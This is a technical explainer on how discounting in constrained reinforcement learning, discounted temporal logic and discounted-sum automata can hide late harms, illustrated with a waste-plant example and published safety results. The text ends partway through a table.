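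With a limit of 10 in every state, this requirement rejects the storage policy at step 0, because the policy leads to step 542, where the discounted sum over the rest of the run is 10.02. This holds no matter when treatment stops working, since a planner can predict the violation and must choose treatment while it is available. The requirement also rejects the policy that becomes dangerous at step 230, because the discounted sum from that step on is 100. Both rejections depend on a model that includes the later harm.

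The stronger requirement makes planning harder. In ordinary constrained MDPs, an optimal policy can choose its actions from the current state alone. Gan and Mandal use a small example to show that the stronger requirement can make earlier states matter too. A process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to the same third state. One action there brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other brings neither. The cost limit is 0 in the first starting state and 1 elsewhere. A policy that uses only the current state must always decline the reward, because taking it would break the limit for runs from the first starting state. If the policy also remembers the starting state, it can take the reward on the half of runs that begin in the second.

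Finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Nearly optimal policies with memory are easier to compute. For each state, Gan and Mandal's algorithm keeps a set of pairs of expected reward and expected cost that a compliant policy might achieve. It starts with all conceivable pairs and repeatedly removes those whose cost exceeds the limit and those that no action can produce from the remaining pairs. For a fixed γ and small tolerances on reward and cost, the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

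The algorithm places the pairs on a grid that gets much finer as γ approaches 1. With costs and rewards between −1 and 1, a tolerance of 0.1 on the total reward and 0.2 on the limits, the paper's formula gives about 40 billion grid points per state at γ = 0.99. The program avoids examining every point by searching for the corners of each set. The paper demonstrates it on a problem with four states and five actions, far fewer than a real plant would have.

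If the limit is 10 in every state, no policy qualifies when there is even a tiny unavoidable chance of an accident that causes 1,000 units of harm. Once the accident happens, the harm over the rest of the run is at least 1,000. Designers would have to set a higher limit for accident states, which the definition allows.

A slow, steady harm still passes every check. If the plant does 0.1 units of damage at each step, the discounted cost of the rest of the run is exactly 10 at every step, so the plant never exceeds its limit. After 10,000 steps, it has done as much damage as the leak.

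## What does a cap on discounted cost guarantee about a trained policy?

Engineers who train a system by trial and reward often give it two signals, a reward for doing its task and a cost for unsafe behaviour, and limit the cost with a discounted budget. They then look for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost stays within the budget. An MDP with both signals and a budget is a *constrained MDP*. The waste plant becomes one if output earns the reward and damage incurs the cost.

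*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes this as the formulation behind most existing work on safe reinforcement learning. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) and *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) still start from it.

### Putting a price on cost

Nobody knows in advance which policies comply, so a training method cannot simply search among those. *Lagrangian* training turns the budget into a price instead. Write J_r for the expected discounted reward, J_c for the expected discounted cost, B for the budget and μ for the price of one unit of cost. The method looks for a policy that maximises

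J_r − μ(J_c − B),

and it alternates between two updates. First it improves the policy at the current price, as if each step earned its reward minus μ times its cost. Then it changes the price to μ + η(J_c − B), or to zero if that is negative, where η is a small step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Optimisation theory calls the policy the primal variable and the price the dual one, hence the other name, *primal-dual* training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as often the most practical way to train constrained policies.

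In the plant, the stored waste adds only 0.043 to the discounted cost, and the cap is 10. The penalty weight on that cost therefore falls at every update until it reaches zero, and from then on the controller trains on output alone. If the tank leaked at step 100, the discounted cost would be 366, and the penalty weight would rise until treating the waste scored higher in training than storing it.

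A trained policy may also exceed the discounted budget itself. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) proves that if rewards are bounded and some policy meets the constraint with room to spare, then adding the constraint to the objective with the right penalty weight gives a problem with the same optimal value as the constrained one. Its convergence theorem for the algorithm also assumes that each round of training finds a nearly optimal policy for the current penalty weight. Even then, the theorem bounds the value the algorithm reaches but does not guarantee that the final policy meets the budget.

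Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, give a guarantee that needs no such assumption about the policy. Their method raises the penalty weight on cost each time the measured cost is over budget. As long as this weight never reaches its ceiling, the excesses cannot keep accumulating, so the average measured cost over N updates exceeds the budget by at most a term proportional to 1/N. Simsir and colleagues point out that this does not ensure any single policy or episode stays within budget, because the average covers all the policies tried during training.

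Belouadah and colleagues measured how closely trained policies keep to a cost limit of 25 per episode, comparing their own method with eleven others on nine simulated robot tasks. PPO-Lag, a standard Lagrangian method, ended with an average cost above the limit on four tasks, the highest being 30.5. One known cause is that the method adjusts its penalty for cost too late, so the penalty is still low when violations begin and still high after they stop. The new method adds a correction that acts as soon as the policy exceeds the limit, and its average cost was below 25 on all nine tasks.

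### From a budget to a probability of harm

If a trained policy meets its budget, its expected cost is within the limit, but individual runs can still exceed it. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability over the learning process, that every policy selected has an *expected* cost within the limit. An operator usually wants to know a different probability, which is how likely the system is to do harm by a given date.

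A budget on discounted cost does give an answer. Let every unsafe step cost 1, and let pₜ be the probability that the system is in an unsafe state at step t. The expected discounted cost is then p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …. Suppose it is at most δ. Every step up to T has a weight of at least γᵀ, so

γᵀ(p₀ + p₁ + … + p_T) ≤ p₀ + γp₁ + … + γᵀp_T ≤ δ.

The chance of at least one violation by step T is no larger than the sum p₀ + p₁ + … + p_T, which counts a run with several violations several times. Therefore

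P(any violation by step T) ≤ δ/γᵀ.

The table shows how small the discounted cost must be for this bound to guarantee a risk of at most 1 per cent.

| Safe up to step | Largest δ at γ = 0.99 | Largest δ at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.0090 |
| 500 | 0.000066 | 0.0061 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000043 | 0.0037 |
| 2,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0014 |

For 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, δ must be about 4 in 10 million. This bound cannot be improved in general, because a policy that is unsafe only at step T, with probability δ/γᵀ, has an expected discounted cost of exactly δ. The bound improves if violations are permanent. A system that stays unsafe from step T onwards incurs a discounted cost of γᵀ/(1−γ) instead of γᵀ, so at γ = 0.99 the permissible δ is a hundred times larger, or about 4 in 100,000.

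A budget small enough to limit the risk of a violation at step 1,000 to 1 per cent allows a violation at step 0 in only one run out of 2.3 million. A policy with a slightly higher risk at step 0 and none afterwards would fail, although it is far safer than a policy that passes with a 1 per cent risk at step 1,000. The budget is also hard to check by sampling, because a single early violation in two million runs would put the estimate over the limit. If the engineers instead ran the system for 1,000 steps and counted violations without discounting, a 1 per cent risk would show up within a few hundred runs.

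Some methods count only the first violation and discount it. Simsir and colleagues train a network to estimate the expected value of γ^T, where T is the step of the first violation and γ^T is taken as zero if there is never a violation. The bound above applies to this quantity too. They note that a small value can mean either that a violation is unlikely or that it is far away.

The bound becomes much tighter if the budget must hold again after every possible history, as Gan and Mandal require. Suppose the limit is δ whenever the system is still safe, and higher once the violation has happened. From any safe state, the chance of a violation within the next 100 steps is then at most δ/γ¹⁰⁰, which is 2.73δ at γ = 0.99. Ten 100-step stretches cover 1,000 steps, so the total risk is at most 27.3δ. A δ of about 3.7 in 10,000 therefore guarantees a total risk of at most 1 per cent. This is roughly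 850 times the δ needed for the same guarantee with a single budget at the start. The risk bound also grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially.

### The safe-horizon theorem

Paternain and colleagues reached the δ/γᵀ bound by a different route. They call a policy (1−δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1−δ, the system stays inside a given safe set at all times. Standard training methods cannot optimise this probability directly, so they replace it with a discounted sum of the probabilities of being safe at each step:

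Σ γᵗ P(safe at step t) ≥ (1 − δ + ε)/(1−γ).

The number ε tightens the constraint. The theorem for tasks that never end assumes that the training method can reach some policy that is (1 − γᵀ(1−γ)δ)-safe. Under this assumption, setting ε to δ[1 − γᵀ(1−γ)] ensures that at least one policy meets the constraint and that the solution is (1−δ)-safe up to step T.

With this ε, the right-hand side is 1/(1−γ) − δγᵀ. Because the weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1−γ), the constraint caps the discounted sum of the probabilities of being *unsafe* at δγᵀ. For a 1 per cent risk over 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, this cap is again 4 in 10 million.

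The assumption is even stricter: in the same example, it requires that a policy exist whose chance of *ever* leaving the safe set is about 4 in a billion. This assumption serves only to ensure that the constraint can be met, and a policy that fails late might also meet it. But an engineer who wants to rely on the theorem as stated must know that a nearly perfect policy exists before training one that is guaranteed to be 99 per cent safe only up to step T.

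For tasks of fixed length, the same paper has a companion theorem without discounting. The constraint limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ, and the solution is (1−δ)-safe for the whole episode. For a 1 per cent risk of failure over 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.01, and the theorem assumes there is a policy that fails about once in 100,000 episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit would have to be 23,000 times smaller.

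Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, went on to constrain the probability itself. They required the system to stay safe at every one of a finite number of steps with probability at least 1−δ, and used no discount factor. This avoids a second weakness of sums, which count a violation once for every step it lasts. If 1 per cent of runs leave the safe set and each stays outside for ten steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, ten times the limit of 0.01, even though the policy is exactly as safe as the operator asked.

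Chen and colleagues proved that the best reward under the direct constraint is at least as high as under the undiscounted sum. The advantage is at most μδT/(T+1), where μ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier in the problem with the sum, so the gain is small when the safety constraint is easy to satisfy and larger when it is hard. The direct constraint had been hard to train with because training needs a gradient, a formula for how the probability of staying safe changes as the policy changes. Earlier work by the group supplied one, and the 2023 paper derives a less noisy version. For slow harms, the more important difference is that a violation at step 1,000 now counts as much as one at step 1, although violations after the last step still do not count.

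Wagner and colleagues instead set the budget to zero. They argue that a positive budget suits wear or battery use, but not collisions, where no amount is acceptable. With a budget of zero, the discount factor has no effect on the guarantee, because δ/γᵀ is zero for every T. When costs are never negative, the discounted sum can be zero only if the probability of any violation is zero.

In finite MDPs, an idealised form of their method converges to zero cost whenever a zero-cost policy exists. But training stops after finitely many updates, and if any cost remains, the guarantee again depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a remaining discounted cost of 0.001 guarantees a risk below 1 per cent only up to step 229. A system with some unavoidable risk, such as a pump that may fail whatever the controller does, cannot meet a zero budget.

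### Trained on one sum, scored on another

Lim and Yoo define their budget as a limit on discounted cost but note that many safety tasks limit the undiscounted total per episode. They warn that the limit and the sum must be on the same scale. Belouadah and colleagues also define cost with discounting, and they list γ = 0.99 for all twelve methods in their table of training settings. In their results, however, they compare the average cost of an episode with the limit of 25.

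The discounted and undiscounted sums can differ widely. Suppose 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode are unsafe, each at a cost of 1. At γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is 22.2 if these are the first 25 steps, about 2.5 if they are spread evenly and 0.0012 if they are the last 25. Someone who mistakenly applied the limit of 25 to the discounted sum would accept a policy that is unsafe at every step from 138 to the end, a total of 862 steps.

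Simsir and colleagues avoid that mistake by using the two sums for different purposes. Their budget of 25 limits the undiscounted cost of an episode, and the penalty weight also responds to undiscounted costs. The policy, however, learns from a penalty based on their discounted estimate of the first violation. A late violation therefore counts in full toward the penalty weight but hardly changes the penalty for the early action that caused it. It helps that the penalty applies at every step leading up to the violation. If rewards and violations both have a discount factor of 0.99, a violation that is certain to occur at step 1,000 lowers the discounted reward from the start by about 0.044 times the penalty weight, compared with 0.00004 times the weight for a single discounted penalty. The weight would still have to rise to about 23 to outweigh one extra unit of reward at step 0, and it has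 a maximum value.

Undiscounted totals include late violations, provided that they happen before the episode ends, but do not show when they happened. The results of Belouadah, Simsir, Lim and their colleagues therefore cannot settle how much late harm a discounted training signal lets through. Lim and Yoo measured a different mismatch, between training on stretches of ten steps and a limit on whole episodes. When the method reused the cost of the last completed episode, the average cost was 55 and 66 on two tasks with a limit of 25. They then tried two estimates that covered all parts of the episode, each with a safety margin added. The estimate based on sampled costs brought the average down to between 14 and 21. The one based on a network's predictions of future cost brought it down only to between 22 and 27, which was over the limit in some set-ups. These results show how much depends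 on the cost estimate, but they do not measure the effect of the discount factor. A direct test would train one method with several cost discount factors on a task with late hazards and record the step of each violation.

### When a lower discount factor works better

The experiment closest to such a test concerns rewards, and part of its result favours discounting. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, trained a simulated robot on three tasks of up to 2,000 steps. In PointTSP, the robot must visit 15 zones as quickly as possible. TimedTSP adds a deadline to each zone, and the episode ends if any deadline passes. In ColourMatch, visiting a zone changes its colour, and the robot must make six zones match.

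They trained policies with PPO, a common method that keeps each change to the policy small, using discount factors of 0.99, 0.9975 and 1. They then scored the policies by *undiscounted* reward, which counts later rewards as much as earlier ones. Lower discount factors, which reduce the weight of later rewards during training, still led to better final results on all three tasks, most clearly on TimedTSP.

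The explanation is noise in PPO's estimates of how much reward will follow from each state. Without discounting, these estimates must cover up to 2,000 uncertain steps. Li and colleagues ran the same policy 20 times from the same starting point and found that the variance of the total reward grew drastically with episode length at γ = 1, but stayed fairly low at 0.99. They then changed PPO to also learn how uncertain each estimate is and make smaller corrections when uncertainty is high. The table gives average undiscounted rewards over 500 runs (five trained policies on 100 random maps each).

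| Method | PointTSP | TimedTSP | ColourMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, γ = 0.99 | 23.48 | 14.15 | 16.45 |
| Modified PPO, γ = 1 | 23.36 | 16.19 | 16.33 |
| Two-level method, γ = 1 for the upper level | 24.24 | 21.95 | 18.95 |

The modified version performed about as well as discounted PPO on two tasks and clearly better on TimedTSP, but it generally needed more training data. In the two-level method, an upper policy picks the next zone and a lower one steers the robot there. The upper policy makes far fewer decisions per episode, so it could learn stably without discounting. The method depends on a person specifying that zones are what matter in the task.

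On one TimedTSP map that Li and colleagues examined, two zones were about to expire at the start. Every run of the modified, undiscounted version went to those two first. Discounted PPO always went to the nearest zone, and most of its runs soon failed. As in the waste plant, a small early gain outweighed a larger later loss, though here the loss was a missed deadline and not a safety violation.

Dropping the discount on *cost* can also destabilise training. *SaFormer* (2023) compares methods that learn from fixed records of past behaviour. With a cost discount factor of 1, two established methods became extremely unstable and produced policies that broke the cost limit. The paper's own method, which predicts actions from a sequence of past steps and a stated limit, still performed well. These results support discounting during training as a way to reduce noise, but engineers can train with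 γ = 0.99 and still judge the finished policy by its undiscounted cost.

Most language model training already uses no discounting, though *ProCredit* is an exception, with a factor of 0.95 per turn. When γ = 1, capping the expected number of violations at δ also caps the probability of any violation during the episode at δ, however late it occurs. Harm that appears after the last turn still has no weight. If a safety budget used a factor of 0.95 per turn, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1 per cent over 50 turns would require a discounted cost below 0.0008.

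### Separate factors for reward and cost

Reward and cost can have different discount factors. An engineer could keep γ = 0.99 for rewards, because it steadies training, and use 0.999 for costs. The leak at step 1,000 would then add 368 to the discounted cost, so storing the waste would exceed the budget of 10. The δ/γᵀ bound would then guarantee a risk of at most 1 per cent over 1,000 steps if the discounted cost were capped at 0.0037, whereas γ = 0.99 requires a cap of 0.0000004.

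The price of this is a more complicated policy. In a Lagrangian with factors γ_r for reward and γ_c for cost, step t contributes γ_rᵗ times its reward minus μγ_cᵗ times its cost. Dividing by γ_rᵗ shows that one unit of cost at step t is worth

μ(γ_c/γ_r)ᵗ

units of reward at the same step. With a single factor the ratio is 1 and the price never changes, so the same state always calls for the same trade-off. With 0.999 for cost and 0.99 for reward, the price grows by about 0.9 per cent per step and is some 8,500 times higher at step 1,000 than at the start. The best policy may take a risk early on and refuse the same risk later in the same state.

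Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz worked out the general theory in the 1990s. They studied finite models in which the objective and the constraints have different discount factors. They proved that if any policy satisfies the constraints, some optimal policy uses the step number only up to a certain step and depends on the state alone after that. This fits the formula, because the more slowly discounted quantity dominates in the long run. A network that receives only the current state cannot represent the early part of such a policy, which depends on the step number. It can still stay within the cap, but may earn less reward.

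Giving cost its own discount factor, γ_c, extends how far ahead harm counts, but harm far enough in the future still adds very little to the sum. At γ_c = 0.999, a leak at step 10,000 adds 0.045, about as much as the leak at step 1,000 added under the original factor.

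## What does "never" mean in a temporal logic with discounting?

Engineers often write requirements such as "the tank never leaks" in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language for describing runs, without using a sum of costs. LTL combines statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the tank is leaking", with operators for time. "Eventually p" is true of a run if p holds at some step, now or later, and "always p" if p holds at every step. "Never harm" means "always no harm", or equivalently "not eventually harm". In ordinary LTL, one harmful step makes this false, whether it comes at step 3 or step 3 million.

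### From true and false to a number

Ordinary LTL also takes no account of how long an "eventually" takes. If every request must eventually get a response, a server that answers in one step and a server that takes a year both comply. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, wanted to tell such servers apart. They replaced true and false by a value from 0 to 1 that falls with the waiting time. A *discounting function* sets how fast it falls, and any strictly decreasing function that tends to 0 will do, such as γⁱ or 1/(i+1) for a wait of i steps. With γⁱ, the rules are:

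- A basic statement has the value 1 if it holds at the current step and 0 if it doesn't.
- "Not φ" has the value 1 minus the value of φ.
- "φ or ψ" has the larger of the two values, and "φ and ψ" the smaller.
- Discounted "eventually φ" multiplies the value of φ at each step i by γⁱ and takes the largest result (strictly, the least upper bound).
- Discounted "always φ" means "not discounted-eventually not φ".

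At γ = 0.9, a response after three steps gives "eventually a response" the value 0.729.

The last rule determines what happens to safety. Suppose harm first occurs at step t. Discounted "eventually harm" has the value γᵗ, because the first harmful step has the largest weight. Discounted "always no harm" therefore has the value

1 − γᵗ,

which is also the score that de Alfaro gave in 2003 to a run that first leaves the safe set at step t. If γ is 0.9 and the specification requires a value of at least 0.99, a first violation at step 43 fails with 0.9892, and one at step 44 passes with 0.9903. The table gives the first step at which a violation passes.

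| Required value | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 230 | 2,302 |
| 0.99 | 44 | 459 | 4,603 |
| 0.999 | 66 | 688 | 6,905 |
| 0.999999 | 132 | 1,375 | 13,809 |

The same 459-step delay brought the leak of 1,000 within a budget of 10, because 10 is a hundredth of 1,000.

The logic is more lenient than a discounted sum in one respect, because only the first harmful step affects a run's value. A run with one violation at step 44 therefore has the same value as a run with a violation at every step from 44 on. Under a discounted sum with γ = 0.9, the second run's penalty would be ten times as large as the first's.

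A required value of exactly 1 restores the ordinary meaning of "never", because any violation, however late, leaves the value below 1.

### What the discounting was for

Almagor and colleagues were concerned with promptness. They did not use a deadline because it would divide waits sharply into acceptable and unacceptable, and they argue that "near" and "far" have no such boundary. Their argument is sensible for response times.

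Discounted "always" is also useful when it is better for something to end later. One of the paper's examples is a disk whose bits occasionally flip. Its error-correcting procedure adds errors at first, then removes more of them the longer it runs. The formula gives a higher value the sooner the procedure restarts and the longer each run lasts. The formula's outermost operator is an ordinary, undiscounted "always", so one very short run lowers the value no matter when it happens.

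When the event is a harm rather than termination, the same operator gives a higher value the later the harm occurs. Nakagawa and Hasuo write in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) that a violation in the far future "only has a small negative impact". De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues had earlier added discounting to a *branching-time* logic, whose formulas can describe all possible futures or some possible future, in *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* (2003; journal version 2005). They point out that their discounted "always" also gives a system a higher value the longer it works well, even if it is certain to break eventually.

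Statements in such a logic can also hold to a degree, for instance when a plant's performance is rated from 0 to 1. The value of discounted "always" is then 1 minus the largest discounted shortfall. At γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 5 per cent at step 0 gives 0.95, and a total failure at step 299 gives slightly more, about 0.9505. A plant that has already had the small shortfall can therefore fail completely at step 299 without lowering the value.

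Almagor and colleagues also allow values to drift towards a number z instead of 0 as the wait grows. With z = 1/2, a distant event is neither good nor bad. Late harm still gets little weight. By their definition, "eventually harm" has the value z if harm never comes and z + γᵗ(1−z) if it first comes at step t, so the difference between the two values shrinks to 0 as t grows.

### What an algorithm can decide

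*Model checking* means determining whether every run of a given system satisfies a formula. In the discounted version, a system's value is that of its worst run, and the problem is to determine whether this value is at least a given threshold. Almagor and colleagues prove that this problem is decidable for any set of discounting functions, meaning that some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time.

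The usual method translates a formula into a finite-state machine and searches for a run of the system that the machine accepts as a violation. A discounted formula can take infinitely many values, but the machine can remain finite by tracking the value that the rest of the run must still achieve. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the machine is testing whether "eventually a response" has a value above 0.7. If no response comes at step 0, the rest of the run must have a value above 0.7/0.9, or 0.778. Further steps without a response raise this threshold to 0.864, 0.960 and then 1.067. No value can exceed 1, so the machine needs only the first four thresholds, from 0.7 to 0.960.

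To check "always no harm" with a required value of 0.99, the machine tests whether "eventually harm" has a value above 0.01. That threshold rises above 1 after 44 steps, so nothing from step 44 on can change the verdict. Nakagawa and Hasuo call such a point an *event horizon*, and it serves the same purpose as the tail bound does for sums. The search can stop there only because the specification allows harm that first occurs at or after that step. If the required value is exactly 1, there is no event horizon, and the algorithm replaces the discounted operator with the ordinary one.

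For exponential discounting, the problem is in PSPACE in the size of the formula and the threshold, so the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with them. It is in NLOGSPACE, a much smaller class, in the size of the system. Ordinary LTL has the same complexity, so discounting a safety requirement doesn't lower the complexity class for an engineer who has a finite model. Discount functions that fall more slowly have a more distant event horizon. For a required value of 0.999999, the horizon is at step 132 with 0.9ⁱ and at step 999,999 with 1/(i+1).

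Adding an operator that averages the values of two formulas makes model checking undecidable. The proof uses discounting to count. After i copies of the letter a, the formula "a until not a", with discounting, has the value γⁱ. Averages can compare two such counts, i and j, with a formula whose value is

1/2 − |γⁱ − γʲ|/2,

which equals 1/2 only if the counts are equal. With this test, a formula can check whether a run correctly records the steps of a two-counter machine, a simple program that adds to, subtracts from and tests two counters. An algorithm for model checking would then determine whether any such program halts, which no algorithm can do.

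The average is attractive because it can express trade-offs, such as reaching a goal soon while avoiding some event for as long as possible. Nakagawa and Hasuo show that an algorithm can still find a run whose value is within a chosen margin of the best, because the margin again provides an event horizon. But the best run may do harm. At γ = 0.9, a run that reaches its goal at step 5 and does harm at step 30 averages 0.774, while a run that reaches the goal at step 10 and never does harm averages 0.674.

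De Alfaro and colleagues include a discounted average along a run in the branching-time logic, and their algorithms still take time polynomial in the size of the system. For MDPs, the time grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

*Discounting in Strategy Logic* extends the approach to several agents, with formulas that express what a group can achieve by choosing its strategies. If strategies depend only on the current state, model checking is PSPACE-complete. If they can depend on the whole history and discounting is exponential, each additional alternation between "there is a strategy" and "for all strategies" adds another exponential to the bound on running time. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) studies, without discounting, whether a group has a single strategy that achieves a temporal goal and keeps a long-run average above a threshold.

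### Small changes and learning

A second argument for discounting is that yes-or-no verdicts are fragile. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a system that should stay in a safe state. One action keeps it there for ever, and the other makes it leave with a tiny probability δ at each step. If δ is unknown, no fixed number of trials is enough to tell the actions apart. So no learning method can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for every ordinary LTL formula after a number of mistakes that depends only on the problem's size and the desired accuracy.

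Discounting removes the obstacle by making the choice between the risky and safe actions matter less. Suppose δ is one in a million and γ is 0.99. A policy that always takes the risky action eventually leaves the safe state with probability 1, yet its expected value for discounted "always safe" is 0.9999, compared with 1 for the safe policy. A learner that picks the wrong action is therefore still nearly optimal by this measure. De Alfaro and colleagues had already proved that their branching-time logic is robust to such small changes in probabilities.

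Alur and colleagues choose a number of steps T such that γᵀ is no larger than the tolerated error, and their learning method optimises over only those steps. For a tolerated error of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, T is 459. The error guarantee requires every operator in the formula to be discounted, so it does not cover an ordinary "always".

If all operators share one discount factor, the value of a formula equals a discounted sum of rewards from a finite-state machine that reads the run, so the formula is a discounted-sum specification in another notation. For "always no harm", the machine gives a reward of 1−γ at each step before the first harm and nothing afterwards. If t steps precede the first harm, the discounted sum is 1 − γᵗ. With several discount factors, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory, and Alur and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can compute one exactly.

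They also show that contradictory demands can be partly satisfied under discounting. "Always p and eventually not p" is false on every run in ordinary LTL. When both operators are discounted with γ = 0.99, the best policy keeps p true for about 69 steps, one half-life of the discount, and then breaks it, for a value of about 0.5. If p means "no harm" and the task requires breaking it, the highest-value policy avoids harm for one half-life and then causes it.

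### Discounting the wait but not the harm

The logic of Almagor and colleagues keeps the ordinary operators beside the discounted ones, so a specification can discount waiting and still count every harm in full. Suppose operators of the waste plant must respond to alarms. A suitable formula is

always (no leak) **and** always (if there is an alarm, then discounted-eventually a response).

The first part has the value 1 or 0. The second depends on the longest wait in the whole run. Its "always" is not discounted, so an alarm at step 10,000 counts as much as one at step 0. If that wait is w steps, the formula has the value γʷ on a run without leaks and 0 on a run with a leak at any time. The table compares this formula, at γ = 0.9, with a version that also discounts "always no leak".

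| Longest wait | First leak | Leak and wait discounted | Only wait discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | never | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| 1 step | step 44 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 1 step | step 5 | 0.410 | 0 |

The fully discounted version ranks a faster plant that leaks at step 44 above a slower one that never leaks. In the mixed version, requiring any value above 0 rules out every leak, and requiring a value of 0.7 also limits waits to three steps.

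The effect of discounting depends on which operator is discounted. If the outer "always" of the alarm requirement were discounted, the value would still be 0.99 when an alarm at step 44 was never answered. "Not discounted-eventually a leak" is equivalent to "discounted-always no leak", so it is not a strict ban on leaks. Discounted "until" is stricter. Under the definition of Almagor and colleagues, "no leak until shutdown" has the value 0 if a leak comes before the shutdown, however late, and otherwise γⁱ for a shutdown at step i. But it does not restrict leaks after the shutdown, when stored waste may do its damage.

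The learning guarantee is lost with an undiscounted "always", so engineers need either a model of the system or extra knowledge about its probabilities. For example, if every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, trying an action 4,603 times in a simulator would reveal a dangerous outcome, if one is possible, with 99 per cent probability.

Averaging the formula's value over runs causes a further problem when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one policy responds within one step but leaks on 1 per cent of runs, while another takes up to three steps and never leaks. At γ = 0.9, the first has an expected value of 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 and the second only 0.729, so the policy that leaks scores higher. Judging each policy by its worst run avoids this, but gives every policy the value 0 if some small chance of a leak is unavoidable. In that case, the specification can cap the probability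 of a leak separately and use the discounted formula only to rank the policies that stay under the cap.

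## How does an algorithm check a discounted-sum specification?

The easiest specification to check is a limit on the expected discounted cost of a finite MDP. Let V(s) be the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from state s. Bellman's split of a run into its first cost and the rest gives the *Bellman equations* for these values:

V(s) = the minimum, over all actions a, of c(s, a) + γ · E[V(next state)],

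where c(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s and E is the average over the possible next states. There is one equation per state, and linear programming solves them in polynomial time for any rational γ.

Suppose that at each step the plant has a one in 1,000 chance of a spill that does damage worth 100. Without inspections, at γ = 0.99, V = 0.1 + 0.99V, so V is 10. If an inspection costs 0.02 per step and halves the risk, V = 0.07 + 0.99V, so V is 7. The verifier then only has to compare the result with the budget.

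A budget that every run must meet is no harder to check once the policy is fixed. The algorithm takes the maximum over the possible next states instead of the average. In the spill example without inspections, the worst run has a spill at every step, and its discounted sum is 100/0.01 = 10,000.

The problem gets harder when the limit depends on what happens during the run, or when the specification caps the probability of crossing a threshold.

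### Specifications as automata

A *discounted-sum automaton* is a finite-state machine that reads a sequence of events. Each transition has a weight, and the value of a run is the discounted sum of its weights. In a *deterministic* automaton, the current state and the next event determine the transition, so each sequence of events has exactly one run. A *nondeterministic* automaton can have several transitions from the same state for the same event, and the value of a sequence is the largest value among its runs. *Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata* (Boker and Henzinger, 2014) uses the smallest value instead, but multiplying all weights by −1 converts one convention into the other.

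Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *QuAK*, describe the basic questions about such automata:

- *Emptiness*: does any sequence of events have a value of at least v?
- *Universality*: does every sequence have a value of at least v?
- *Inclusion*: does every sequence have a value in automaton A that is no larger than its value in automaton B?

Inclusion is the general form of the verification problem. Bansal (2020) explains in *Automata-Based Quantitative Reasoning* that A can represent the system and B the specification. A then gives the cost of each sequence of events, B gives the maximum cost allowed for it, and inclusion means that the system never exceeds that maximum.

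Suppose the plant does no damage in a calm step and 4 units in a stormy one, while its permit allows 1 unit per calm step and 3 per stormy step. Because the permit is a deterministic automaton, the algorithm can subtract the allowance from the damage at each step and search for a run on which the differences have a positive discounted sum. This takes polynomial time for any rational γ, including 0.99, even if the system's automaton is nondeterministic.

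At γ = 0.99, the plant fails if there is a storm at every step, because its discounted excess is then 100. But if the first 69 steps are calm, the discounted unused allowance adds up to 50.02, and storms at every later step add a discounted excess of only 49.98. The plant then complies, although it exceeds its allowance by 1 unit at every step from step 69 on.

Suppose there are two permits, and the regulator applies whichever is more generous over the whole run. This specification is nondeterministic. To find a violation, an algorithm needs a sequence of events on which the plant exceeds both permits, and it cannot discard either permit early, because later events may make that permit the more generous one. Universality is difficult for the same reason. Emptiness remains easy because the algorithm only has to find one run with a high enough value.

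| Question | Deterministic | Nondeterministic, 1/γ a whole number | Nondeterministic, other rational γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptiness | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Universality | polynomial time | PSPACE | open |
| Inclusion (type of the specification) | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | open |

A problem is *PSPACE-complete* if it is in PSPACE and at least as hard as every other problem there. *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025) proves that, for any rational γ, universality and inclusion are in PSPACE for *functional* automata, which are nondeterministic automata in which all runs on the same sequence have the same value.

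### Gap values

The algorithms for integral discounting track a *gap value*, the discounted sum that the rest of the run would need in order to land exactly on the threshold. Before step 0, the gap value g equals the threshold. After a step with cost a, the new gap value is

g′ = (g − a)/γ.

This is the same update that Sootla and colleagues apply to the remaining budget.

If step costs lie between 0 and C, the rest of the run can add anything from 0 to C/(1−γ). A gap value in that range is *live*, because the run can still end on either side of the threshold or exactly on it (at each end of the range, one side is out of reach). If the gap value is below 0, the run has exceeded the threshold. If it is above C/(1−γ), the run will stay below the threshold whatever happens.

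Take γ = 1/2, whole-number costs from 0 to 3 and a budget of 4. The live range is 0 to 6.

| Step | Cost | Discounted sum so far | New gap value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
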